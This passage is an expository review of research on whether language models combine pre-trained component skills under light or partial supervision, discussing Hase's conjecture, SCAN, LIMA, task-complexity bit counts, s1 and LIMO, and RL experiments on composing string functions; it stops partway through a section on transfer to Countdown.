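# Pre-training and the combination of skills from partial supervision in language models

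## The question and the conjecture behind it

Language models often do well on problems harder than any their trainers supervised them on. For example, showing a model a few high-school science questions with correct answers can raise its accuracy on college questions almost as much as showing it college questions would. In 2024, the AI researcher Peter Hase guessed that this happens because pre-training, the longest stage of training, has already taught the model the component skills, so a little incomplete supervision is enough to combine them. Others think that combining skills is a separate skill that needs its own training, or that models combine skills much less than they seem to. The disagreement matters most for tasks so hard that nobody can write the correct answers, because developers then have to predict a model's success from what it can do on easier tasks.

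### A toy task

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested small language models on two operations on five-digit strings. The operation f moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The operation g adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 48213 becomes 78213. A model that performs each operation without error might then be given the prompt f(g(48213)). It has to apply g first and then f to the result, which gives 82137. Applying f first and then g gives 12134, which is wrong.

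Here f and g are *primitives*, component skills that a task needs and that a tester can check one at a time. Much of the literature calls them building blocks or atomic skills. *Composition* is choosing, ordering and chaining primitives to solve a task that none of them solves alone. The *composition depth* of a problem is the number of primitives in the chain, two for f(g(x)) and four for f(g(g(f(x)))). Depth is a crude measure of difficulty. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target number. The models learned balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, and among expressions of equal depth, those with most of their structure on the right stayed fragile.

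A model can learn its primitives, and perhaps its ability to compose them, at several points in training. The first and by far the largest stage is *pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict text. Everything afterwards is *post-training*, which takes two main forms. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model imitates worked examples. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a checker marks each one, usually by the final answer alone, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. If no attempt succeeds, this kind of RL has nothing to reinforce.

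*Partial supervision* means correct examples or rewards for only some of what the target task needs. If the task is to compute f(g(x)), the supervision could be separate examples of f and g, with none that combine them. It could also be easier cases of the target task, such as two-step chains when the test has three steps. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a result of the second kind, where each step is a whole question. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69% on three-question chains after RL that included two-question chains, compared with 40% after RL without them.

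Nearly every dispute about these stages involves *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves f(g(x)) in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@100 of about 63% and a pass@500 of about 99%, so the same model can look incompetent or highly skilled depending on k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that with an astronomical number of attempts even random text would contain a correct solution, and that in mathematics a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. They therefore limited k to practical values, up to about a thousand, and read a sample of the successful solutions.

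### Networks that knew the parts and failed the whole

For a long time, studies generally found that neural networks could not do this. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and they doubted that networks would show the same regularity. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the networks of their day with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the sequence of actions it calls for. "Jump twice" calls for JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and run twice" calls for two left turns, a jump and two runs.

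In Lake and Baroni's hardest test, the networks saw "jump" often during training, but only as a one-word command. They saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, so the training data showed plainly what "twice", "opposite left" and "and" do to a verb. Lake and Baroni then tested the networks on commands that combine "jump" with these words. The best of the 180 network designs they tried got 1.2% right. When they held out commands at random instead, the best design got 99.8%.

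In a typical run, the network that did best overall got only two combined commands right. Both started with a plain "jump" followed by a separate command for another verb, as in "jump and walk around left thrice". The network's representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was not close to any other, so training had not taught the network that "jump" is the same sort of word.

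Two further results from the same experiments show that the networks could compose under some conditions, which the usual retelling leaves out. When Lake and Baroni showed the networks "turn left" only as a command on its own, as they had with "jump", the best network scored 90.3%. It did better than with "jump" because the left-turn action occurs throughout the training data as part of other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen the action in many contexts. And when the training set included some combined "jump" commands, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38% with eight examples and 88% with thirty-two. These networks could therefore recombine a part they had seen in varied contexts but, unlike a person, could not do so from a single bare definition.

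Two later datasets, built from more natural English, showed the same pattern. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) had models produce the logical form of sentences in which, say, "hedgehog" is the object of the verb, after training in which it was only ever the subject. Accuracy fell from 96–99% on ordinary test sentences to 16–35% on these. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) had networks turn questions about films and companies into database queries (the CFQ dataset). Accuracy fell from over 95% to under 20% when the test questions combined the same elements in new ways.

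Some of this was due to the tests. *ReCOGS* (2023) traced a good part of the difficulty of COGS to incidental details of the required answer format, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) disputed that SCAN necessarily tests for strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) showed that a network built to handle syntax and meaning separately did substantially better on SCAN. But none of the networks in the three original studies had any pre-training. Each began with random weights and learned only from the dataset in question. Keysers and colleagues listed pre-training among the things they thought worth trying next, and pre-trained models have since solved SCAN with suitable prompting.

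### What Hase conjectured

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured *easy-to-hard generalisation*, or performance on hard problems after supervision on easy ones only. They found that easy examples usually gave at least 70% of the benefit of hard ones, which is difficult to reconcile with the results on SCAN. They briefly suggested that a model like Llama-2-70b, which they used, has probably "learned much more during pretraining" than the networks in the older studies, and that a few easy examples bring out the relevant knowledge. They added that they did not think they were teaching the model entirely new skills.

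In August 2024 Hase, who had just finished his doctorate, discussed this work on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research, in the episode *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. Filan asked how the result was possible, given that nobody gets through college on a third-grade education. Hase replied that he suspected the explanation was latent skills from pre-training. He said that models will have seen hard problems during pre-training and may have learned outright how to solve some of them.

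Filan then said that if the model had already learned how to do the hard tasks, either the experiments tell us little about tasks that no model has learned, or models have learned a great deal that they do not show, and a nudge will bring it out. Hase thought that both situations could arise. For a truly novel task, he said, the better comparison was the older work on combining known parts, in which networks often failed. He guessed that his own results looked so different because pre-training had left "some of the right building blocks in place", and language models were getting better at combining them from "an incomplete partial amount of supervision".

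The conjecture is about both building blocks and combining them, though people tend to remember only the building blocks. Hase said models were getting better at combining them, but did not say where that improvement comes from. He offered all of this as speculation, and neither the interview nor the paper describes an experiment that measures a model's building blocks separately from its ability to combine them.

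### Three claims that run together

"The model already has what it needs" can mean at least three different things.

It can mean that the primitives are *necessary*: a model that lacks g will not solve f(g(x)). This is close to a truism, since a correct solution has to carry out the steps. But it is harder to test than it looks, because a model that fails a test of g may still be able to use g in another setting. Qu took models that could do f and gave them 300 worked compositions, without ever showing them g alone. The models used g correctly in some complete solutions but scored about zero when prompted for g alone.

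It can mean that the primitives are *sufficient given light supervision*. This is the central claim of Hase's conjecture, and its strength depends on what counts as "light". Thirty-two combined "jump" commands are very few examples, but they do show the skills being combined, while practice on f alone and g alone does not. A result with one kind of supervision therefore may not hold with the other.

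Or it can mean that the model already holds whole solutions, and that training only makes it produce them more often. Yue and colleagues argue this for RL. By their analysis, the starting models could already produce, before RL, the solutions that the RL-trained models produced. On this reading, post-training is pure *elicitation*, meaning that it brings out abilities the model already has and teaches no new ones.

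To distinguish the last two, Qu uses two measurements of the starting model. *Full-solution support* is how readily sampling the model within a feasible budget produces complete correct solutions, and Qu estimates it with pass@k at the largest feasible k. *Primitive coverage* is how reliably the model carries out each primitive when the prompt names the operation and supplies the correct intermediate result, so the model doesn't have to combine primitives. If the model succeeds at a problem's j-th primitive with probability q_j, the problem's coverage is the minimum of the q_j, because one unreliable step can make the whole solution wrong.

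A model can have high coverage without high support. Suppose it executes every primitive perfectly but picks the right next one only a tenth of the time. It will then produce a correct four-step solution about once in 10,000 attempts, and its pass@64 will be about 0.6%. *Tropical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the probability of sampling a chain of d fragments in one piece shrinks exponentially with d, even if the model has already produced each fragment in some attempt. After fine-tuning on f and g separately, three of Qu's models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none of the three solved any of 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts at each.

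In the interview, Hase touches on both readings, and high scores after easy supervision are consistent with either. If a model learned to solve certain hard problems outright during pre-training, its success on them is not evidence that it can combine skills. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that some of their test questions were in the pre-training data. If the model instead learned component skills, and a few examples teach it to combine them, its success might extend to problems that nobody has written down.

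### Three positions and where they part

One view, close to Hase's original conjecture, is that pre-training supplies the basic skills and most of the ability to combine them, and that light, partial supervision supplies the rest.

The closest rival to this conjecture is that a model can have every basic skill and still be unable to combine them, because composing is a separate skill that needs practice on composed problems. In experiments for *Select and Improve* (2026), the model had the separate skills, but RL extended chaining to longer problems only when the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them, RL achieved nothing. But Yuan and colleagues had reported in 2025 that RL can teach such compositions from separately mastered parts, so even people who think composing can be learned disagree about what has to come first.

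Sceptics hold that models mostly reuse patterns close to those in their training data, and that what looks like composition is only resemblance to those patterns. They rely on evidence like that in *OMEGA* (2025), which found that models trained with RL to be good at two mathematical skills separately almost always failed on problems that needed both. The paper allowed for possible exceptions where the two skills are conceptually close.

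The three positions disagree on four points that experiments can reach.

1. *Whether the pre-trained model holds whole solutions or only their parts.* Whole solutions would make the success of light supervision unsurprising and leave little for a separate skill of composing to explain. Those who think composing must be learned need cases in which the parts are present and the wholes are missing. A sceptic expects whole solutions mainly where the training text contained something similar.
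2. *How much practice at combining a model needs once it has mastered the parts.* The answers run from a handful of examples, perhaps with no compositions among them, through a real course of training on composed problems, to the sceptic's view that practice on some combinations does little for unfamiliar ones.
3. *Whether the parts have to come from pre-training.* Hase gave pre-training the credit. If primitives that a model picks up later, in fine-tuning, combine just as readily, then what counts is having them, and the conjecture is wrong about where they must come from.
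4. *Whether training on easy problems carries over to hard ones.* If light supervision is enough, the carry-over should be large wherever the primitives are sound. If composing needs practice, the easy problems must themselves involve some composing. If models lean on familiar patterns, accuracy should drop as the hard problems come to look less like the easy ones, even when they need no new primitive.

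## The view that light supervision is enough

If a small amount of information turns a pre-trained model into a good solver, the model must already have contained most of what solving requires. Hase's conjecture and a wider literature on elicitation rely on this inference. It is attractive because a model's failures alone reveal little about its abilities. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning, and that more data can raise accuracy in both cases. The two cases may differ in how much information the model needs, just as someone who already speaks French only needs to be asked to use it, while someone who doesn't may need a two-year course.

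### Twenty-two examples for SCAN

Lake and Baroni's networks trained on thousands of SCAN commands and still failed on new combinations. Five years later, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, solved the same dataset by prompting a language model with twenty-two examples, without further training.

The method has two stages. In the first, the prompt shows eight long commands broken into shorter ones, and the model breaks up a new command in the same way. For example, "look around right thrice and walk" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". In the second, the prompt shows fourteen commands translated into actions, and the model translates the pieces one at a time, with its earlier answers added to the prompt. When the model reaches "look around right thrice", the prompt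 already contains its translation of "look around right".

With this method, code-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, scored 99.7% on a version of SCAN in which the test commands call for longer action sequences than the training commands. It did equally well on the other versions. Specialised systems of the time needed the whole training set of more than 15,000 examples.

When Denny Zhou and colleagues gave the model the same fourteen translations without the eight decompositions, it got 16.2%. So the supervision was light, but the part that made the difference showed the model how to compose. The supervision was also nearly complete, since they chose the fourteen translations to cover the meaning of every SCAN construction, including combined commands such as "run and look twice". Eight decompositions are enough because, as *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language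 Models* (2022) explains, a grammar of only 20 rules generates all the commands. The model contributed the ability to pick up a small language from a few examples and apply it consistently. That is much more than the networks of 2017 could do, but less than working out how to combine the parts unaided.

The same paper has a simpler task in which the model joins the last letters of a list of words. The longest example in the prompt had three words. Accuracy was 94% on lists of four and 74% on lists of twelve, and most of the errors were dropped or duplicated letters. The model had the right procedure but made mistakes carrying it out, which happens more often when there are more steps.

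### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) presented the best-known version of the elicitation view, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and alignment (the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people.

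To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and good responses, without any RL. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Human judges compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with far more post-training, in 65%. The fine-tuned model also beat a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Training on just 30 sample conversations greatly improved its multi-turn dialogue.

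This is weak evidence about composition. Many of the prompts asked for advice or stories, where tone and format matter a lot and there is often no chain of steps to get right. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) object in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* that such experiments show that light methods can align a model to a certain degree, but not how far the hypothesis holds. A claim about "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" is also hard to refute when nobody has defined those terms.

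### Counting the bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace those terms with a number. They define a task T as a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs. The *task complexity* of T at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

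A second version gives the program free access to a model's weights, θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

A program written from scratch to solve 90% of primary-school word problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic. A program that can call a language model might need only a few lines of code and a prompt. The difference between the two lengths, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own but simple given a pre-trained model. The definition sets no threshold for "simple", so the paper plots the whole trade-off between program length and score.

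No algorithm can compute these quantities exactly in general. But any program that reaches the target score gives an upper bound, namely its own length, so the job is to find short programs that work. Vergara-Browne and colleagues build them in three ways:

- A *prompting* program stores a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts them in front of every question.
- A *data* program stores training examples, fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and then answers the questions.
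- An *adapter* program stores a small set of extra weights and adds them to the model.

The first two kinds use the model itself to compress the text they store, so text that the model predicts well takes up few bits. The length includes the script and everything it stores, but not Python, its libraries or the work of finding the program.

The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion, taken from the end of their main pre-training stage. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, they scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest to 72.2%. That is the length of a short paragraph, and most of it may be overhead, since the script of a prompting program takes 3,704 bits before it stores any examples. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter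 model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Following instructions with checkable conditions, such as "do not use commas", took more. The models reached their best scores on that task with slightly over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes, which is still far less than the tens of terabytes of text in pre-training.

Later gains require much longer programs than the first ones. To get from 72.2% to 78.4% on GSM8K, the largest model needed a program of 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%, and still longer programs brought no substantial improvement. Earlier critics had argued against the hypothesis because a few examples do not bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the program length needed depends on the score, so a model can be easy to adapt to a good score and hard to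 adapt to an excellent one. That is a fair answer, but it makes the hypothesis weaker than "post-training only teaches format".

They then compared the same models with random weights, after pre-training and after post-training. With random weights, no program they tried got the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pre-training, the best program reached 67.6%, so pre-training had made high scores reachable, but some models still needed long programs to reach them. The pre-trained Olmo3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score, and SmolLM3 kept improving up to 50 billion bits. SmolLM3's 3 billion 16-bit weights total 48 billion bits, so a program of that size is about as large as a full set of replacement weights. That is too much information to count as light supervision, though a shorter program that does as well may exist. After post-training, the models came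 close to their best scores with about 10,000 bits, and SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easier to reach. However, the post-training of both models included training data for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test, and they acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect they attribute to post-training. SmolLM3 also went through a middle stage of training on 3.2 trillion tokens (word fragments) between its pre-trained checkpoint and post-training, so post-training itself may not account for all of the effect.

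### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025 two groups applied the argument to competition mathematics. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a model on 1,000 questions with long written-out reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised the score from 26.7% (8 problems) to 50.0% (15 problems). When they also added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to end its reasoning, it solved 17. They suggest that the model already had the ability to reason from pre-training and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Their best evidence is that only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct by their own grading. Since nearly half were wrong, the examples probably taught the model a way of working more than they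 taught it mathematics.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, raised the score from 16.5% to 57.1% with 817 examples. (The two papers' starting scores for the same model on the same exam differ by ten points, so differences of a few points between the papers mean little.) Fine-tuning instead on 100,000 solutions of a more conventional kind lowered the score to 6.5%. Ye and colleagues propose that the number of examples a model needs depends on how complete its pre-trained knowledge is and how good the examples are, whatever the difficulty of the target task. To test the role of pre-trained knowledge, they fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design whose pre-training had included less good mathematical data, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0%. This supports Hase's emphasis on pre-training, but imperfectly, because both models had also been through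 post-training.

These datasets had few examples, but making them took a lot of work. Muennighoff and colleagues had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that scored 60% on the same exam, write all the solutions, and then cut 59,029 questions down to 1,000. A model trained on a random thousand from the pool scored 36.7%. A later version, s1.1, used solutions from another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that strong models solved too often. They collected solutions from people and from models, including DeepSeek-R1, and picked the best after studying them together.

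A defender of elicitation can reply that the source of the examples doesn't matter, because a text of a given length holds a limited amount of information, and the student must already have had whatever else it needed. I think this reply is right about the information, but it doesn't show that the rest came from pre-training, since the student had also been through post-training.

These datasets also differ from the partial supervision in Hase's conjecture because each example is a full solution to a hard problem, with every choice of the next step written out. They show that a model can learn from few demonstrations of composing, but not that it can learn to compose from separate parts or easier cases. More demonstrations also still helped. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples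 could ever match that.

### Steering a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for the latent ability inside the network. They paired base models, which had only been pre-trained, with reasoning models made from them. They then used a three-step procedure to try to get each base model to perform like its reasoning model without changing the base model's weights.

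1. They record the reasoning model's internal activations as it solves problems and use a small sparse autoencoder, a network that sorts activations into recurring patterns, to group its sentences into 5 to 15 categories. Checking an intermediate result is the kind of behaviour they are after.
2. They run the reasoning model's solutions through the base model and find the tokens on which the two disagree about what comes next. For each category they then learn a vector that, when added to the base model's activations at those points, makes it more likely to continue as the reasoning model did.
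3. At test time the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model follows along. Where both predict the same token, that token stands. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the matching vector steers the base model.

If this hybrid performs nearly as well as the reasoning model, then the base model could already make the moves, and training mostly taught its partner when to make them. For four reasoning models trained by RL alone, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap in accuracy, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, with steering on only 5–12% of tokens. For models whose training had included imitating worked reasoning, the average was about 11%. Three of the pairs share the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and their scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, show the contrast:

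| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT on a stronger model's solutions | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Recovery depends on the choice of vector. In two of the RL pairs, steering with a randomly chosen category cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

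Small models and easy problems raise the 76% average considerably. On MATH500, the hybrid recovered 95% and 83% of the gap for the two smallest RL pairs, but only 50% and 60% for the two largest. The whole gap for the smallest pair was about nine points.

A bigger problem with using this result to support light supervision is that the hybrid gets fresh guidance on every problem from a model that has been through RL, whereas the 4,358-bit program for GSM8K is fixed before it is given any questions. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors, used sparingly, cannot convey the answers, and they are probably right. But the guidance does convey which move to make next, and choosing and ordering moves is a large part of composition. The result therefore fits the view that composition needs its own training at least as well as it fits Hase's view. The comparison is loose, because checking and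 backtracking are general reasoning habits rather than task-specific primitives like f and g.

It is also unclear whether base models can always make moves such as backtracking. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found closely aligned directions for backtracking in a base model and the reasoning model fine-tuned from it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either direction made the reasoning model backtrack but had no effect on the base model. A base model can apparently represent something related to backtracking without using it to backtrack.

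The low recovery for distilled models is hard to reconcile with the claim that fine-tuning on another model's solutions "just activates" an existing ability. Venhoff and colleagues think that such fine-tuning teaches new ways of reasoning, though they allow that their vectors may have missed some that the base model already had. The distilled models they studied also trained on far more than a thousand examples, so both claims could be true, each for the amount of training data it is based on.

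### What a short program leaves open

Task complexity counts the length of a program and ignores how long it runs. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game would be short but would take impossibly long to choose its first move. Similarly, a program containing a generator of practice problems, a checker and an RL loop could train a model for months before answering its first question and still be only a few kilobytes long. For f and g, the generator and the checker would take a few lines. A task can therefore have low complexity given a model even if the model needs extended practice at combining. The data programs already work this way on a small scale, since they fine-tune the model as they run and only the stored examples count toward their length. Task complexity measures how much information someone has to supply, which can be far less than the model has to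 learn.

Some tasks are also simple to solve without a model. A few lines of Python compute f(g(x)), and a modest program could apply SCAN's 20 rules, so a short prompt that solves either task is not evidence that the model has a lot of relevant knowledge. The superficial alignment hypothesis is about tasks that are complex without a model, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues cannot measure that complexity, because they would have to find the shortest program that solves the task without one. It is reasonable to assume that this program would be long for word problems in ordinary English.

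Even then, a model that needs little supervision for a task may be recalling solutions to similar problems rather than combining skills, since a short prompt can trigger either. For example, the models that needed less supervision after post-training had trained on data for the very tasks in the test. To tell recall from composition, researchers have to sample the base model many times to see what it can already produce, and test it on combinations it has not met.

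Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only whole tasks, but bit-counting could still help if researchers also applied it to the parts of a task. Suppose that one short program gets a model to perform each primitive reliably, and that a program for the combined task needs hardly any more bits and no long training run. Then the model would have needed little beyond the primitives to learn to combine them, as Hase guessed. This test would require primitives that no short program can perform without the model, because otherwise the program could do the combining itself.

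## The view that combining skills must itself be learned

The closest rival to Hase's conjecture is the view that post-training can teach a model composition as a general skill, so that practice combining some primitives makes it better at combining others. The generality matters because nobody can write examples of every combination.

If this view is right, a model that has learned the individual skills should still combine them badly until it has practised some combinations. Practising combinations should help far more than extra practice on the individual skills, and the benefit should extend to longer chains and to skills that never appeared in the combined examples.

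### Counting combinations

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, treated the ability to combine skills as a quantity that grows with scale. They started from scaling laws, the observed pattern in which a language model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow, and used a statistical framework to relate this error to competence at the basic skills behind language tasks. Roughly, a passage of text usually calls for several skills at once, so a model that keeps improving at predicting text must also get better at using skills together. Their analysis implies that competence at groups of t skills emerges at much the same scale as competence at each skill alone. They call this "slingshot generalization" because it seems to give a model more competence than the usual theory of learning from examples would allow.

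This argument is about pre-training, so it supports Hase's view at least as much as his rivals' views. If a model learns to combine skills as it learns the basic skills, it has little left to learn in post-training.

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test. The tester picks k skills and a topic at random and asks the model for a short text on the topic that uses all k skills. With k = 3, a prompt might ask for two sentences about gardening that contain a metaphor, a logical inference and a piece of everyday physics. A second language model grades the text. Each of the 101 skills had a Wikipedia entry, so a model had probably read about all of them. But these skills form about 79 million sets of five, and pre-training text cannot contain examples of more than a few of those sets.

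Zhao, Kaur and colleagues recount in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) that GPT-4 could combine five or six skills, while LLaMA-2-70B-Chat struggled with three. Only GPT-4 got full marks on at least 15% of the three-skill prompts. Few models of 2023 could therefore combine three skills, although most knew the skills individually.

Skill-Mix tests only one part of composition, the ability to meet several requirements at once in a short text. The prompt names the skills, so the model does not have to choose them, and no skill needs the output of another, so their order hardly matters.

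### Practice on pairs and triples

GPT-4's advantage might have come from its size, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether a modest amount of training could help smaller models catch up. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 13,957 short texts by GPT-4, each of which used one, two or three skills and had received full marks.

The researchers divided the 101 skills by category into 53 training skills, all literary or rhetorical, and 48 held-out skills, which covered reasoning, logic, common sense, physical knowledge, pragmatics and the understanding of other minds. The texts with two or three skills used only training skills, while the single-skill texts covered all 101. Fine-tuning therefore included the held-out skills one at a time but never in combination.

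The share of texts with full marks on held-out skills, for the LLaMA model, was as follows:

| Fine-tuning texts | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Single skills only | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One, two or three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

Training on single skills nearly doubled the model's single-skill score, to 87%, but barely changed its three-skill score, which was 5%. If successes on each skill were independent, the model would show all three together about 66% of the time. Some shortfall is expected because three skills have to fit into two sentences. But adding pairs of skills to the training data raised the three-skill score fivefold, while the improvement in single skills, from 87% to 95%, would explain a rise of only about a third.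 Most of the gain must have come from practice at combining skills. Zhao and colleagues call what the model learned a "meta-skill".

Mistral, the smaller model, went from 8% to 49% on three held-out skills. Texts with more skills were also more effective for training. Training on 8,000 texts, including about 2,000 with three skills, gave better results than training on 10,000 texts with only one or two.

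The improvement at five skills is too small to be strong evidence. The LLaMA model went from 0% to 2% on held-out skills, and to 6% when the prompts drew on all 101 skills. GPT-4 wrote the training texts and also marked the results, so it might have favoured models that had learned to write like it. However, the findings held up when Zhao and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to mark the results instead.

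### Teaching f and g before f(g(x))

A model may have read thousands of texts that combine rhetorical devices, so Skill-Mix cannot show that combining them was new to it. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 string functions with meaningless names, so the model could learn what each one did only from the experimenters. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeats, turning "hello" into "helo", and another function appends a string's reverse, turning "abc" into "abccba". They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages.

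1. *The primitives.* Yuan and colleagues showed the model a function's definition and asked for its output on a string of 3 to 10 characters. They kept the correct answers, with their reasoning, and deleted the definition from the prompt. Then they fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. To predict the answer from the name alone, the model had to memorise what each function does. None of the examples combined two functions.
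2. *The compositions.* The prompts now contained nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)), without definitions. Yuan and colleagues divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on compositions from one group and tested it on compositions from the other.

In the second stage they compared RL on single functions, on pairs and on a mixture, rewarding only a correct final string in each case. After RL on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems, but fewer than 25% of pairs and almost no chains of three or more. If each step had been 90% reliable, with no other source of error, it would have solved 81% of pairs and 73% of triples.

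When the training data included pairs of functions, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. The training data contained no chains that long, and no combinations of the functions used in them.

Yuan and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the model's answers to chains of three functions. Before RL on pairs, more than half of the answers dealt with one function and ignored the rest, and over a third misread how the functions were nested. Afterwards, no answer ignored the nesting, 28% were correct, and 55% followed the right plan but got at least one function's output wrong. Those errors are to be expected, because some functions lengthen the string, so the next one may have to work on more characters than the model had practised with.

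The first-stage model also could not match these gains through repeated sampling. On chains of five, the RL-trained model led it by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. On single functions and pairs, the lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues suspect that Yue's group saw only this pattern because its starting models could already solve most of the test problems, which left little for them to learn from RL.

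### Imitation against reward

Yuan and colleagues ran the same experiment with rejection fine-tuning, a form of SFT. In each of several rounds, the model attempted the two-function problems and then trained only on its correct attempts. Accuracy on chains of three functions improved by less than one percentage point, even though the problems were the same as in RL and the model learned from its own attempts in both cases.

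Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give a possible reason why reward succeeds where imitating successes fails. They pre-trained a small model on chains of symbol-rewriting steps so that they could check every step it later took. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first and then levelled off. It produced many invalid rewrites that looked like shortcuts, while RL concentrated on valid ones that the model could reuse. A filter that checks only the final answer lets some bad reasoning through, and the model then learns to imitate it. RL also makes failed attempts less likely, so it tends to suppress shortcuts that work only occasionally.

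However, copying bad reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied sequences of insertions and deletions in data structures such as arrays and search trees. The SFT data consisted of worked solutions generated from templates, so the reasoning was correct throughout. The fine-tuned model did well on problems of the size it had trained on but much worse on larger ones, where RL held up better.

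However, imitation can teach composition, since the models of Zhao and colleagues learned it from imitation alone. Imitation may have been enough because their task doesn't require a long chain of exact steps.

### A skill that moves to another task

If composing is a skill in its own right, practicing it on strings should also help with other tasks. Yuan and colleagues tested this on the number puzzle Countdown. They first taught a model the string functions and the elementary form of Countdown, then gave it RL on strings only, and tested it on Countdown puzzles with more numbers.

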